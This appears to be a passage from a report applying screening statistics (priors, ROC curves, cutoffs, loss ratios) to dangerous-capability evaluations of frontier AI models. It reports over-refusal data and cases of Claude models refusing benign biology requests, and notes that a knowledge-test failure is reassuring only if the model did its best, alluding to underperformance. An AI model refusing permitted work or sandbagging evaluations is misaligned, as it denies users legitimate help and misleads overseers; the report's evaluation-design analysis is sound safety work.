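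The share of models that have the capability may have risen more slowly than the share given the rating. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls the rating precautionary and says there was no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. GPT-5.6's biology rating is based on scores above the indicative threshold on three of four tests. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to distinguish between models, and that laboratory studies may still change the conclusion.

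The following illustration shows how screening results change as a capability spreads when an evaluator applies the same test and cutoff to 1,000 models from each of five generations.

| Illustration: 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | Clean results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generation 1** | 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
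| **Generation 2** | 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| **Generation 3** | 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| **Generation 4** | 60% | 540 | 40 | 93% | 14% |
| **Generation 5** | 95% | 855 | 5 | 99% | 68% |

Most flags are false alarms in the first two generations, but most are correct from the third onward. The switch happens at a prevalence of 10%. Clean results become less reliable as flags become more reliable, and by the fifth generation two out of three clean results are missed detections. A company that still doubted flags and trusted clean results, based on its experience with the first generation, would then be wrong about most results.

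Pooling the results would hide the differences between the five generations, because their average prevalence is 36%, which is not close to the figure for any of them. Estimates also go out of date quickly, since only eleven months separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.6.

The illustration holds the error rates fixed, although harmless models will probably set off more false alarms as they approach the threshold. If the false alarm rate were 30% from the third generation on, 43% of the third generation's flags would be correct and 82% of the fourth's, so the changeover from mostly false to mostly correct flags would come one generation later.

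### A single model has no prevalence

A sceptic could object that counting other models is irrelevant because a single new model has no prevalence. It either has a dangerous capability or it doesn't, even if nobody knows which yet. In August 2026, for example, Astra either could break into hardened systems or it couldn't, and no statistic about other models affected that.

An AI model either has a dangerous capability or does not, just as a woman with a positive mammogram either has cancer or does not. Her doctor starts from the rate among similar women because, without further information about her, that is a sensible degree of belief that she has cancer. For a single AI model, the *p* in the predictive-value formula is likewise a prior probability. It reflects what the evaluators know, so two evaluators who know different things can reasonably use different numbers.

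Treating prevalence as a prior probability keeps the arithmetic valid but doesn't supply the number. A doctor screening women can use a figure based on thousands of women whose condition doctors later established. An evaluator has only a few related models, hardly any of them checked against a good reference standard, so the prior is still a guess.

The most natural starting point for a prior is the model's previous versions, because a new model that differs little from one without the capability probably lacks it too. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a first success after *n* failures at 1 / (*n* + 2), so eight versions without the capability would suggest a prior of 10% for the ninth. But the rule treats the versions as interchangeable, and successive models usually improve. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that Sol and Terra could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks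 on hardened targets. Less than two months later it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. A prior based only on the earlier models would have been too low.

Scaling trends are meant to correct for this. Models trained with more computing power generally score higher, so a developer can extend the curve to predict the next model's score. But the fit is loose. When Epoch AI estimates the computing power used in training from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

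Scores on individual tests can be more erratic. On a test of predicting which protein variants bind to a target, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 3.5%, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Larger models don't always score higher, either. OpenAI found that the mini version of GPT-5's reasoning model did noticeably better than the full version at simulated attacks on computer networks. Even a perfect forecast of a model's score would not show whether the model could help anyone build a weapon.

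Experts can take all of this into account, along with information that no curve includes. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to trigger the High rating in biology, and one did a month later. The executives forecast the flag well, but their forecast is much weaker evidence about the capability, because OpenAI also decided the rating, as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

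Forecasts can also differ widely, even about quantities much easier to define than danger. Epoch AI's 2025 report projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

### When informed people differ tenfold

Three well-informed members of a safety panel might therefore put the prior at 0.3%, 3% and 30%. The table shows the probability each should assign after a moderate or a strong flag. The moderate flag has the likelihood ratio of 9 used so far, and the strong flag has a ratio of 1,000, which a direct demonstration of the capability might have.

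| Illustration: prior probability | After a clean result | After a moderate flag | After a strong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3%** | 0.03% | 2.6% | 75% |
| **3%** | 0.3% | 22% | 97% |
| **30%** | 4.5% | 79% | 99.8% |

The panel members still disagree widely after the moderate flag, but strong evidence brings them close to agreement. That is a good reason to spend money on better tests instead of arguing about priors.

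They may not need to agree, because the disagreement matters only if it changes what the company does. Suppose the company will add safeguards if the probability of danger is at least 5%. (Where this action point should lie depends on the costs of the two errors.) Dividing the odds at the action point by the likelihood ratio gives the lowest prior that justifies acting:

Break-even prior odds = odds at the action point / likelihood ratio

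The break-even prior odds here are (0.05 / 0.95) / 9, or a prior of about 0.6%. After a moderate flag, the members who began at 3% and 30% should therefore both vote for safeguards, despite their tenfold difference, and the member who began at 0.3% should vote against. For a more drastic step with an action point of 50%, such as abandoning the model, the break-even prior is 10%, so the member who began at 30% should vote for it and the member who began at 3% should vote against.

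Averaging is a poor way to settle the disagreement, because it hides that one member thinks the model is probably harmless and the other thinks it is probably dangerous. The result also depends on when the averaging is done. Averaging the starting estimates of 3% and 30% gives 16.5%, which a moderate flag raises to 64%, while averaging the two members' estimates after the flag gives 51%.

A better report would state the likelihood ratio, the conclusion for each prior in a plausible range, and the break-even prior for each decision. It would also explain what someone would have to believe to hold each prior, for example that the new model is only a minor update or that it continues a steep trend. The panel should set the range before it sees the result, so that nobody can choose a prior to get the answer they want. If the break-even prior is outside the range, the decision is clear. If it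 is inside, the company should admit that the evaluation did not settle the decision and say whose judgement did.

### Prevalence and the per-trial rate

Evaluators usually give a model many attempts at a task, and the share that succeed is its per-trial rate. This rate describes how reliably one model does something, whereas prevalence describes how many models can do it at all. OpenAI, however, uses "prevalence" for what this report would call a per-trial rate when it forecasts that 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's conversation turns would break its harassment policy.

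The average success rate across models can be a misleading guide to prevalence. In an invented example, 50 of 100 models have capability A, and each shows it in 2% of attempts. One model has capability B and shows it in every attempt. If evaluators test every model once for each capability, they should expect an overall success rate of 1% for both, although the prevalence is 50% for A and 1% for B.

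Testing each model repeatedly reveals the difference. With 100 attempts per model, about 43 of the 50 models with A will succeed at least once, while all 100 successes for B will come from the same model. Pooling attempts across models loses this information.

Real capabilities can be as intermittent as A. When OpenAI first tested ChatGPT agent on a simulated attack that required gaining higher access rights in a small network, the model failed all 16 attempts. In a later round, described in the GPT-5 card, it succeeded once in 30. The model need not have improved in between, because if its true success rate was one in 30 all along, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

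## ROC curves and the choice of a cutoff

A success rate such as one in 30 is a score, and somebody has to choose a cutoff, the lowest score that counts as a flag. The invented evaluation used so far has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but only at one cutoff. A lower cutoff would catch more of the dangerous models but also set off more false alarms.

### From scores to a ROC curve

In another invented example, evaluators have scored many models and know from a perfect reference standard which ones have the dangerous capability. The harmless models' scores form a bell curve centred on 0, and the dangerous models' scores form one centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of each group score within one point of the group's average. The curves overlap, so a model that scores 1 could easily belong to either group.

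Sensitivity is the share of the dangerous curve that lies to the right of the cutoff, and the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve that does. With *c* for the cutoff and Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point:

Sensitivity = Φ(2 − *c*)

False alarm rate = Φ(−*c*)

Both rates rise as the cutoff slides down.

| Illustration: cutoff | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the cutoff |
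|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 16% | 0.1% | 55 |
| **2** | 50% | 2.3% | 7.4 |
| **1** | 84% | 16% | 1 |
| **0** | 98% | 50% | 0.14 |
| **−1** | 99.9% | 84% | 0.02 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the cutoff is so high that the evaluation flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where the evaluation flags everything. The curve for a useless test follows the diagonal between these corners, while the curve for a good test bows towards the top left.

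The slope of the ROC curve at any point is the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that cutoff, because lowering the cutoff slightly flags additional dangerous and harmless models in proportion to the heights of their respective bell curves there. In this example, a score of *x* has a likelihood ratio of *e* to the power 2*x* − 2.

The likelihood ratio of a flag is an average over all the scores that trigger it. At a cutoff of 1, a flag has a ratio of 84 / 16, or about 5.3. But a score of 1.1 has a ratio of only 1.2, while a score of 4 has a ratio of about 400. If the prior probability of danger is 1%, a score of 1.1 raises it to 1.2% and a score of 4 raises it to 80%. An evaluation report that gives only the flag, not the score, leaves out most of this evidence.

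### What the area under the curve leaves out

Researchers often sum up a ROC curve by the area under it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it (Bujang, 2026, *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*). The area is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. In the illustration, it is 0.92.

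The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous does. At a cutoff of 2, this positive predictive value is 96% if half the models are dangerous, 18% if 1% are, and 2% if one in 1,000 is, while the area is 0.92 in all three cases.

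The area also doesn't determine the error rates at a particular cutoff. Suppose that on a second invented test the harmless scores are unchanged, but the dangerous ones average 3.16 with a standard deviation of 2. The area is again 0.92. At a cutoff of 3, the second test catches 53% of dangerous models and the first only 16%, with the same false alarm rate. At a cutoff of 0, the first test catches 98% and the second 94%. For a rare capability, the part of the curve that matters most is the far left, where false alarms are few, but that part contributes very little to the area.

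### The cutoff with the lowest expected cost

Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed detection cost *L* units, where *L* is the loss ratio. With prevalence *p*, the average cost of errors per model screened is

*L* × *p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate

*Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, a study of tuberculosis tests for cattle in Chad, uses this formula to choose cutoffs. The lowest-cost cutoff can also be worked out directly. Lowering the cutoff by a tiny step flags a few more models, all of them with scores almost exactly at the cutoff. Each dangerous model among them saves *L* units, and each harmless one costs 1. The step is worth taking as long as the savings are larger, which means flagging a model when

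Likelihood ratio of its score > (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *L*)

Multiplying both sides by the prior odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), turns the left side into the posterior odds and the right side into 1 / *L*. The rule is therefore the same as flagging a model when

Probability of danger > 1 / (1 + *L*)

With a loss ratio of 99, the action point is 1%. If 100 models each have a 1% chance of being dangerous, flagging all of them would on average cause 99 false alarms and prevent one missed detection, so the loss from the false alarms would equal the loss avoided.

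*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) gives an equivalent rule for the slope of the ROC curve. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies such a rule to measurements of liver stiffness, comparing the harm and benefit of treatment. Smits also explains that the cost of an error has to be how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. Correctly flagging a dangerous model also delays its release, so the cost of missing it is the extra harm compared with having flagged it.

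The rule gives a single cutoff only if higher scores are always stronger evidence of danger. On the second invented test, very low scores also come disproportionately from dangerous models, because the dangerous models' scores are so spread out.

For the original pair of bell curves, the best cutoff is

*c* = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − *p*) / (*p* × *L*))

The next table applies it to 10,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

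| Illustration: loss ratio | Action point | Cutoff | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 3.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% | 10 | 5 | 67% | 99.1% |
| **100** | 1% | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 84 | 1,583 | 5.1% | 99.8% |
| **1,000** | 0.1% | −0.16 | 98% | 56% | 98 | 5,565 | 1.7% | 99.96% |

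Every row uses the same evaluation. Someone who thinks a missed detection and a false alarm are equally bad should let 90 of the 100 dangerous models through, because catching more would cause too many false alarms. Someone who thinks a missed detection is 1,000 times worse should choose a cutoff that flags more than half of the harmless models. A low positive predictive value can therefore result from a sensible choice of cutoff.

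The table also shows when testing is worthwhile. With a loss ratio of 1, flagging nothing would give a loss of 100 units and using the test gives 95, so the test barely helps. With a ratio of 1,000, flagging everything would give a loss of 9,900 units, and the test reduces this to about 7,100. The reduction is largest with a ratio of 100, where the loss falls from 9,900 units to about 3,200. At that ratio, the prior is almost exactly at the action point, so nearly any result can change the decision.

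A tenfold disagreement about either the prior odds or the loss ratio moves the best cutoff by 1.15 points. If the loss ratio stays at 100 while a capability spreads from one model in 1,000 to half of all models, the best cutoff falls from 2.15 to −1.30. These disagreements matter less with a better test. If the two groups' averages were four points apart instead of two, a tenfold change would move the cutoff by only 0.58 points. At 1% prevalence and a loss ratio of 100, the better test would catch 98% of dangerous models with a false alarm rate of 2.3%, and 30% of the models it flagged would be dangerous.

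The calculation works in reverse too, because any cutoff is the best one for some loss ratio. Bujang notes that screening programmes for rare conditions often aim for a specificity above 99%. In the illustration, 99% specificity requires a cutoff of 2.33, which catches 37% of dangerous models. At 1% prevalence, this is the right choice only for someone who considers a missed detection about seven times as bad as a false alarm. A company that has never discussed a loss ratio still has one implied by its cutoff, and it should check whether it agrees with that ratio. (How large the ratio ought to be is the subject of the next section.)

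### Youden's index

Many medical researchers avoid the question of how harmful misses are relative to false alarms by choosing the cutoff that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the illustration, the index peaks at 0.68 at a cutoff of 1. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, notes that the maximum lies where the two score distributions cross. That point doesn't move when the prevalence or the relative harm of the two errors changes.

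Youden's index is appropriate for two equally important errors only at a prevalence of 50%, as Smits showed 16 years before Bujang described it as particularly appropriate for such errors. Where the curves cross, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the cost rule gives a loss ratio of (1 − *p*) / *p*. Using Youden's index therefore means treating a missed detection as 99 times as bad as a false alarm at 1% prevalence, 999 times as bad at 0.1%, and equally bad at 50%. This is also why the table's cutoff for a loss ratio of 100 is almost the same as Youden's.

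Smits illustrates the problem with two invented groups of 120 people and three possible cutoffs. Each cutoff has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, so the middle cutoff has the highest Youden's index in both. But if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the strictest cutoff is better for the group with 25% prevalence.

Smits doesn't reject Youden's index altogether. When a disease is rare and a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment, the index's heavy weight on missed cases may be about right. For AI models, its main defect is that it gives less weight to each missed model as a dangerous capability becomes more common, although a missed model is no less harmful than before.

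Machine-learning researchers have their own index, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined it on R-Judge, a set of 571 records of AI agents' behaviour, 52.7% of them labelled unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a Youden index of zero but an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

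### Ruling out and ruling in

An evaluation can also have two cutoffs. Evaluators rule the capability out below the lower one, rule it in above the upper one, and leave the scores in between, the grey zone, for further study.

The simplest method Landsheer compares sets the lower cutoff where sensitivity is, say, 95% and the upper cutoff where specificity is 95%. In the illustration, those cutoffs are 0.36 and 1.64, and the 31% of models that score between them are left undecided. But at 1% prevalence, only 11% of the models above the upper cutoff are dangerous, so calling them "ruled in" would be misleading.

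A second method starts from the probabilities that would justify each decision. Landsheer describes an example in which the prior probability of iron deficiency was 10%. The researchers wanted a risk of no more than 0.1% before ruling the condition out, because missing a patient would be serious. They accepted a probability of 70% for ruling it in, because treating a healthy person does little harm. The available test was too weak to meet these thresholds for most patients and left 88% without a decision.

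Suppose a company rules the capability out in an AI model when its probability is below 0.1% and rules it in when the probability is above 50%. These are the action points in the last and first rows of the cost table, so the cutoffs are −0.16 and 3.30. Of the 10,000 models, the evaluation rules in 15, ten of them dangerous. It rules out about 4,340, two of them dangerous, and leaves about 5,650 in the grey zone. The company can respond differently at each cutoff, for example by investigating further above the lower one and halting development above the upper one.

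When a condition is rare, the share of all those tested that a test rules out is close to its specificity at the lower cutoff. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) makes this point about AI devices that could remove healthy women's mammograms from a radiologist's list. In the illustration, the specificity is 44% and the evaluation rules out 43% of models. A company therefore doesn't need to know the exact prevalence to estimate how much of the deeper testing a rule-out test would save.

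Leaving cases undecided complicates the reporting of error rates. Landsheer applied the first method to a blood test for carriers of a muscle-wasting disease, in a sample of 75 carriers and 134 other women. It left 53% of the women undecided. Among the rest, specificity was 86% rather than 95%, because the grey zone contained most of the healthy women the test would have classified correctly but none of the 5% it misclassified. An AI evaluation with a grey zone should therefore report how many models fell into it, as well as the error rates among the others.

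Several AI developers use something like two cutoffs. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" for each of its critical capability levels, and a model that reaches one is assessed more closely. A template policy from METR covers only ruling out a dangerous capability. It treats a model as below the threshold if the model scores lower than a listed figure on each of several benchmarks, and the figures are set conservatively low.

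### Tests that work in only one direction

Many quick tests check for only one of the things a dangerous model would need, such as knowledge of virology. According to a common argument, a model that fails present tests is therefore probably safe, but passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it may lack the other things it would need.

Failing a knowledge test can be strong evidence that a model is harmless, even if passing says little about whether it is dangerous. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models pass, and so do 60% of harmless ones. Failing has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.4, so it cuts a 1% prior probability of danger to 0.025%. Passing has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.6 and raises the prior only to 1.6%. Both results become less informative as harmless models learn more. Once 95% of harmless models pass, a pass is almost no evidence of danger, while a failure cuts the risk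 only to about a fifth of the prior, and hardly any model fails.

Anthropic (2026) described this situation when it rewrote its safety policy in February. Its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also couldn't argue strongly from these results that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and added safeguards as a precaution.

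Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) found a similar gap between an easy criterion and a harder one in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 people without expert knowledge write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only an ordinary search engine. The easier criterion required experts to rate the instructions as expert-level in at least 10% of the plans written with the model's help. The model met it in all four fields, with between 19% and 69%. The main criterion required the model to improve the plans by a statistically significant margin of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. The model met it only in the radiological field. A company relying on the easier criterion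 would have flagged all four fields, but the main criterion supported only one of those flags. The result on the main criterion could also be wrong, since experts were judging plans that nobody carried out.

The argument is sound for knowledge tests but doesn't apply to every evaluation. Astra's attacks on hardened software came from a test that works the opposite way. Failure would have been weaker evidence than success, because a capable model might have needed more attempts or better tools. Even on a knowledge test, failure is reassuring only if the model did its best.

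A company also doesn't need proof of danger before it acts. With a loss ratio of 1,000, a 0.1% probability of danger is enough to justify acting, and a model with a 1% prior already exceeds that. But if nearly every model passes a test, a company that adds safeguards after a pass is acting on its prior, and it should say so.

### Safety buffers

A model may be below a capability threshold when it is tested and above it a few months later, after more training or with better software around it. Developers therefore set some cutoffs below the threshold to leave a safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes measuring this buffer in months or in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods). Evaluators then look for a set of test results indicating that the model is still one full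 buffer away from the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured its buffer in effective compute. The company planned to test its models at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer. By the next test, a model that had narrowly avoided a flag would have at most two thirds of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected real danger. This works only if ability rises with compute about as smoothly as the company assumed. Google does not specify the size of its buffer, but its framework allows for more frequent tests or different alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing buffer.

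A buffer increases false alarms, just as a high loss ratio does. Lowering the cutoff in the illustration from 1 to 0.5 raises sensitivity from 84% to 93% and the false alarm rate from 16% to 31%. At 1% prevalence, that is equivalent to raising the loss ratio from 99 to about 270. But a buffer allows for changes in the model before the next test, while the loss ratio reflects how bad it would be to misjudge the current model. A company that makes both adjustments should record them separately. Otherwise one team may add a buffer to a cutoff that another team has already lowered, and nobody will know how cautious the final cutoff is.

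When an alert threshold includes a safety buffer, a model can be flagged without having reached the critical level. According to the text in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google's model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as its predecessor had, but not the critical level. Google intended the alert to go off early, but once one model has set it off, similar alerts from slightly better successors provide little new information. Under Google's framework, the company may update the alert threshold if a flagged model turns out to be far from the critical level.

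### Fixing the cutoff before the test

Updating a cutoff may be reasonable, but a developer can also use an update to raise the cutoff after an inconvenient result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, because disagreements at that stage do much less damage than disputes over a result that is already in. It also recommends thresholds specific enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed one. Its example is a model whose code spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time.

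*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models know current Australian clinical policy, illustrates the problem. Its developers raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing results, and they acknowledge that this made it easier to conclude that models fail. In the version they report, the best model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%. The margin of error runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes both pass marks, so the result is inconclusive under either one. Showing that the model was below 95% would take about 350 questions at the same success rate. Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance what to do when the margin of error includes the cutoff. For a dangerous capability with a high loss ratio, the sensible default is to treat such a result as a flag.

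A cutoff chosen in advance can still be a bad one. Gupta and colleagues settled their criteria before collecting data, to prevent people from rationalising the results afterwards, but they based some of the figures on discussions with experts and expect to recalibrate them as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more flexible. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. It asks for a strong overall argument instead, while admitting that people may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

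Anthropic has a point, because a fixed score is useless on a test that every new model passes. But if a developer sets no cutoff, outsiders have no number to check its decision against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for naming biology benchmarks without saying what accuracy would be worrying. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add that companies often rely on private tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm, but found the evidence on biology too thin to support any number.

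A workable compromise is to fix a cutoff for each round of testing and apply any change only to the next model. If evaluators find a serious fault in the test itself, they can publish the verdict under both the old and new cutoffs, so readers can see whether the change altered the decision.

### What a measured ROC curve would require

No developer appears to have published a ROC curve for a dangerous capability in which each case is a whole AI model. The closest equivalent is in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), which varied the cutoff for detecting risky behaviour in 11 models. Detection rates fell smoothly as the cutoff rose, with no clear gap between safe and unsafe models. But without an independent verdict on each model, nobody can tell which detections were right, so neither sensitivity nor specificity can be calculated. One reason for the study's default cutoff was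 that it separated the models' detection rates most widely. That helps to rank models but doesn't take into account how serious each kind of error is, and the study recommends that users adjust the cutoff accordingly.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports sensitivity and specificity for models that judge records of behaviour. An ROC curve drawn from those 571 records shows how well one model classifies records, not how well an evaluation classifies models.

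Medical researchers need many cases to measure an ROC curve. For *A New Model for Screening for Late-Onset Preeclampsia in the Third Trimester*, Jiménez-García, Palacios-Marqués and colleagues (2025) followed 1,580 women until delivery, and 46 developed the disorder, a dangerous condition of late pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The area under the curve for an existing screening formula was 0.87, with a margin of error from 0.81 to 0.92. The formula's recommended cutoff is a risk of 1 in 20, which implies a loss ratio of 19.

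Nobody has 46 independent AI models with the same dangerous capability. If evaluators tested ten and caught nine, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. To show that the false alarm rate was below 1%, they would need to test about 300 unrelated harmless models without a false alarm. Many of those models would also have to be just below the threshold.

The people deciding whether each model really has the capability should not know its score. They should also examine some unflagged models as well as the flagged ones, because otherwise they will never find the dangerous models that the evaluation missed. In the original example of 1,000 models, investigating only the 108 flagged ones would uncover nine dangerous models, and the evaluation's sensitivity would appear to be 100% because it had flagged all nine.

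Cybersecurity is the most promising field for such a study because it has a better reference standard than biology. Evaluators could run an older, cheaper test on models that have since succeeded or failed at breaking into hardened systems. In biology, they could measure how well models help beginners with harmless laboratory procedures, but the resulting curve might not apply to weapons.

Until someone collects such data, developers can try out different assumptions. If the averages in the illustration were only one point apart instead of two, the best cutoff at 1% prevalence and a loss ratio of 100 would be 0.49. The evaluation would catch 69% of dangerous models and flag 31% of harmless ones. A company that wrongly assumed a two-point gap and kept its cutoff at 1 would catch only half of the dangerous models.

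## Weighing false alarms against missed detections

Nobody has measured the loss ratio for a real AI model. But researchers have begun to measure some of the losses from false alarms, and they can split the loss from a missed detection into parts and estimate each separately.

### What a false alarm costs

The developer is the first to pay for a false alarm. In May 2025 Anthropic first applied a stronger set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to one of its models. Anthropic says these included more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that staff also trained classifiers to block help with biological weapons, offered rewards to outsiders who could get past them, and worked with specialist firms that watch black markets for ways to do so. The classifiers need extra computing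 power, which Anthropic called moderate without giving a figure. Some of this spending is useful even if the model is harmless. For example, requiring two people to approve access to the weights makes sense for any company with valuable secrets.

Delay can be a greater burden. The flag on Astra held up parts of its development and release for several weeks. Anthropic estimated in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the general release of its Claude Fable 5 model by weeks or months.

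The best-measured harm from false alarms is to people whose legitimate questions a safeguarded model refuses. The BioTIER test, from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, has 398 risky prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 benign ones that it should answer. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (*BioTIER*, 2026) ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models answered far fewer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) give results for newer models.

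| Measured results on BioTIER | Risky prompts refused | Benign prompts answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5**, October 29, 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% | SecureBio |
| **Claude Opus 5.5**, November 5, 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% | SecureBio |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 96.4% | 76.3% | Marshall and colleagues |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 95.5% | 78.7% | Marshall and colleagues |
| **Grok 4.7**, early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% | SecureBio |
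| **Beam** | 64.6% | 97.2% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 5.6% | about 98–100% | Marshall and colleagues |

Anthropic put ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 but not on its sister model Claude Sonnet 4, which had not come near the threshold. When Marshall and colleagues tested both in 2026, Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the risky prompts and Sonnet 4 refused 28%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the ASL-3 protections, though the models differ in other ways too. These figures give an idea of what changes when a model is flagged, but they are not false alarm rates for model evaluations.

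The benign prompts are also harder than everyday questions. Ten of their 24 topics, including virology and biosafety, are deliberately close to dangerous ones, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mostly refused prompts of that kind. So a score of 76% doesn't mean the model refuses a quarter of all biology questions. Some users, however, have met much cruder refusals. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher reported that an earlier Claude Opus had refused test prompts about the structure of DNA. Opus 5.5 also refused to research a way of removing human DNA from patients' samples, which helps laboratories identify infections. Four leading open-weight models all answered that request, and an expert colleague gave the best two answers 85%.

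The *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that counting refusals doesn't show how much users lose from them. A student may lose a minute rephrasing a question, while a drug developer may be unable to use the model at all. These losses are necessary for protection if the model is dangerous, but they bring no benefit if the flag was a false alarm.

False alarms may also make people less willing to believe later warnings. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI models, and it probably depends on what the developer said. A company that announces a dangerous model and turns out to be wrong will lose more trust than one that said it could not yet rule the danger out.

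### What a missed detection costs

If screening misses a dangerous capability, a company may release the model without the safeguards it needs. The worst outcome would be a disaster that meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Most misses would probably not lead to one, because someone would also have to want to cause it, find the model useful, and succeed at everything the model can't do. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The cases make misuse by trained people more plausible, but they don't show how often it would lead to an attack.

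How long a missed detection matters depends on who controls the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later. Between May and July 2026, for example, the share of risky BioTIER prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its refusal rate on benign prompts barely changed. If the weights are public or stolen, people can run the model without the company's filters, and nobody can recall the copies.

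The loss ratio counts only the harm that a flag would have prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that an unprotected dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million. If half of the potential attackers could get the same help from another model, $250 million of that is avoidable, and safeguards that stop 80% of misuse would prevent $200 million. If the safeguards cost $20 million, including the burden on users, a missed detection costs a net $180 million and a false alarm costs $20 million, so the loss ratio is 9. The ratio would be 99 if the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, and 999 if it were 1 in 10.

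Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of an attack, so the loss ratio can't be estimated precisely. Splitting the ratio into its components at least shows what they disagree about, and why a catastrophic worst case does not automatically make the ratio enormous.

The two errors also harm different people. Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, through delay and lost sales, while most victims of an attack would be strangers to the company. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore use too low a loss ratio. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument for having independent bodies help set risk thresholds, as they do for food and medicines.

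### Safeguard every model, none, or those the test flags

A developer could skip testing and safeguard either every model or none. The next table compares these two policies with acting on the test result, at a loss ratio of 100. One false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

| Illustration: losses per 1,000 models, 90% sensitivity and specificity | Safeguard every model | Safeguard none | Follow the test | Lowest loss | Loss ratios for which testing is best |
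|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevalence 0.1%** | 999 | 100 | 110 | None | 111 to 8,991 |
| **Prevalence 1%** | 990 | 1,000 | 199 | Test | 11 to 891 |
| **Prevalence 10%** | 900 | 10,000 | 1,090 | Every model | 1 to 81 |
| **Prevalence 50%** | 500 | 50,000 | 5,050 | Every model | 0.11 to 9 |

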